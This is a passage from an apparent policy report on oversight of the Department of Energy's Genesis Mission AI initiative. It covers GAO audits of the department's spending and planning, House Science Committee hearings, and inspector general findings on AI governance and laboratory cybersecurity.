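Committing the money can be illegal, although a wrong figure in a budget document is not illegal in itself. Data that GAO obtained through other work suggest that the department committed more than the table allowed in five of the six accounts, again including Science. It may have done so legally, by using money left over from earlier years or moving some between accounts. GAO asked the department to explain by 15 December 2025 and had received no reply by June 2026. GAO says that if the department did overspend,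 it should report a violation of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has provided.

None of this shows that the department took money illegally for Genesis, because fiscal 2025 ended before the Mission began. But the decision helps clarify the dispute over whether Genesis diverts research funds. Officials may usually move money from experiments to AI within one line of the table, such as nuclear physics. They need separate legal authority to spend more than a line allows by drawing on another line. The cuts that Granted AI's blog alleges could therefore have been made legally.

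Congress had less control over the weapons laboratories that year. It exempted three defence accounts from the table, including NNSA's accounts for weapons and nonproliferation.

### The House Science hearings

The House Science Committee has questioned the administration about Genesis at three hearings. In written testimony for the first, in December 2025, Gil grouped the Mission's planned challenges under energy, scientific discovery and national security. AIP reported that Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, was enthusiastic about the Mission at that hearing but warned that cuts to the Department of Energy's grants and staff would affect it.

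Energy Secretary Chris Wright first appeared before the committee in June 2026, 16 months after taking office. *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, said the Mission was imposing a "Genesis tax" on other research. Wright replied that it takes nothing from the Office of Science's research programmes, because scientists in every field can use the AI tools. This does not answer Foster's objection, because a nuclear physicist could find a new AI tool useful and still have lost the grant for an experiment.

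Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, asked how the department would measure its goal of doubling research productivity. Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at whether the country gets $2 trillion worth of research progress for $1 trillion. The speed of drug discovery is measurable, although clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds a drug. The spending comparison restates the goal, because there is no agreed way to put a dollar value on research progress.

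Wright also defended the proposed 54% cut to biological and environmental research. He said Genesis would greatly improve forecasts of where hurricanes will go. It may well do so, but AI weather models learn from records of past weather, and the programme he wants to cut studies the atmosphere.

Foster's complaint about expert advice was the most relevant to assurance. In September 2025 the department merged six single-field scientific advisory committees into one. Foster asked how the department would decide how to split its money between two approaches to fusion without that expertise. Wright answered that it hears about fusion from scientists at the department and its laboratories, at universities and at companies, and probably from more people than before. Foster replied that the department seemed to announce projects "without the independent set of eyes". Many of the people Wright listed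 hope to receive the department's money, and a standing committee of specialists would be better placed to say that a model's results in their field look wrong.

Zhang's account of the hearing includes no questions about whether the Genesis models are safe, secure or accurate. On the accounting dispute, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether Wright had warned his staff that they could face fines or prison for spending beyond what Congress allowed. Wright said that he knew of GAO's findings and that the matter was with the White House budget office. GAO had asked that office for its views in February but received no reply from it either.

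In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, testified to the committee about the agencies' $5 billion commitment to Genesis. The White House had announced the commitment less than an hour earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, so members had little time to prepare questions.

In one of the new projects, the Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, so that disease risks can be detected earlier. The project could help many patients, but it needed careful questioning because models can leak their training data, and veterans could not change their genetic data after a leak.

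### What the auditors found

GAO has criticised the department's planning as well as its spending. A law more than ten years old requires the department to publish five-year spending plans every year. GAO found that the department has done so only occasionally and for only some programmes, and that its fiscal 2026 budget included none, according to E&E News' *DOE ignores directive from Congress to report five-year spending plans*.

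This matters for Genesis, which Gil calls a decade-long endeavour, because Congress is deciding on it one year at a time. There is no public estimate of what the new supercomputers will cost to run in 2030 or how many three-year awards the department expects to make. S. 4664 would have required a five-year projection for each important new technology, but it might not have helped, because the department was not following the existing law.

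In July 2026, GAO (2026) examined the Secretary's memorandum changing how the department oversees its projects. GAO recommended that the department and NNSA each set specific goals and performance measures to assess whether the changes work. The study is not about AI, but Obernolte had asked Wright for much the same thing a month earlier.

The Department of Energy and its auditors sometimes disagree about whether a problem has been solved. The department's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* lists recommendations that GAO still considered open in October 2025. They include two, from an audit of how the department assesses its laboratory contractors' costs, that the department had marked as closed in 2019 and 2020. If the department promises to act on an auditor's advice about AI, it would therefore be worth checking a few years later whether it did.

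The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, addressed AI more directly in a December 2025 report on the department's main management challenges. According to MeriTalk, the inspector general found no department-wide framework for governing AI. The report called for one that reflects how the laboratories develop and use AI, with common standards and ways to reduce risks. The AI Governance Board described earlier does only part of this, because it deals mostly with federal uses of AI and its rules largely exclude the laboratories' research.

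The inspector general also wanted a catalogue of the department's data, with a shared vocabulary for describing them. The Genesis data teams have since made some progress on this. MeriTalk reports no response from the department to the inspector general's findings.

The findings on cybersecurity are more worrying for the reactor model's weights. Some contractors were following outdated security requirements, although the department's directives required them to use the latest guidance. Officials told the inspector general that this happened because the requirements often came without enough money, the chief information officer's authority over individual sites was unclear, and the sites resisted what they saw as "unfunded mandates" and adopted their own solutions. Laboratories would probably also resist a new rule requiring them to test their AI models if Congress did not fund the tests.
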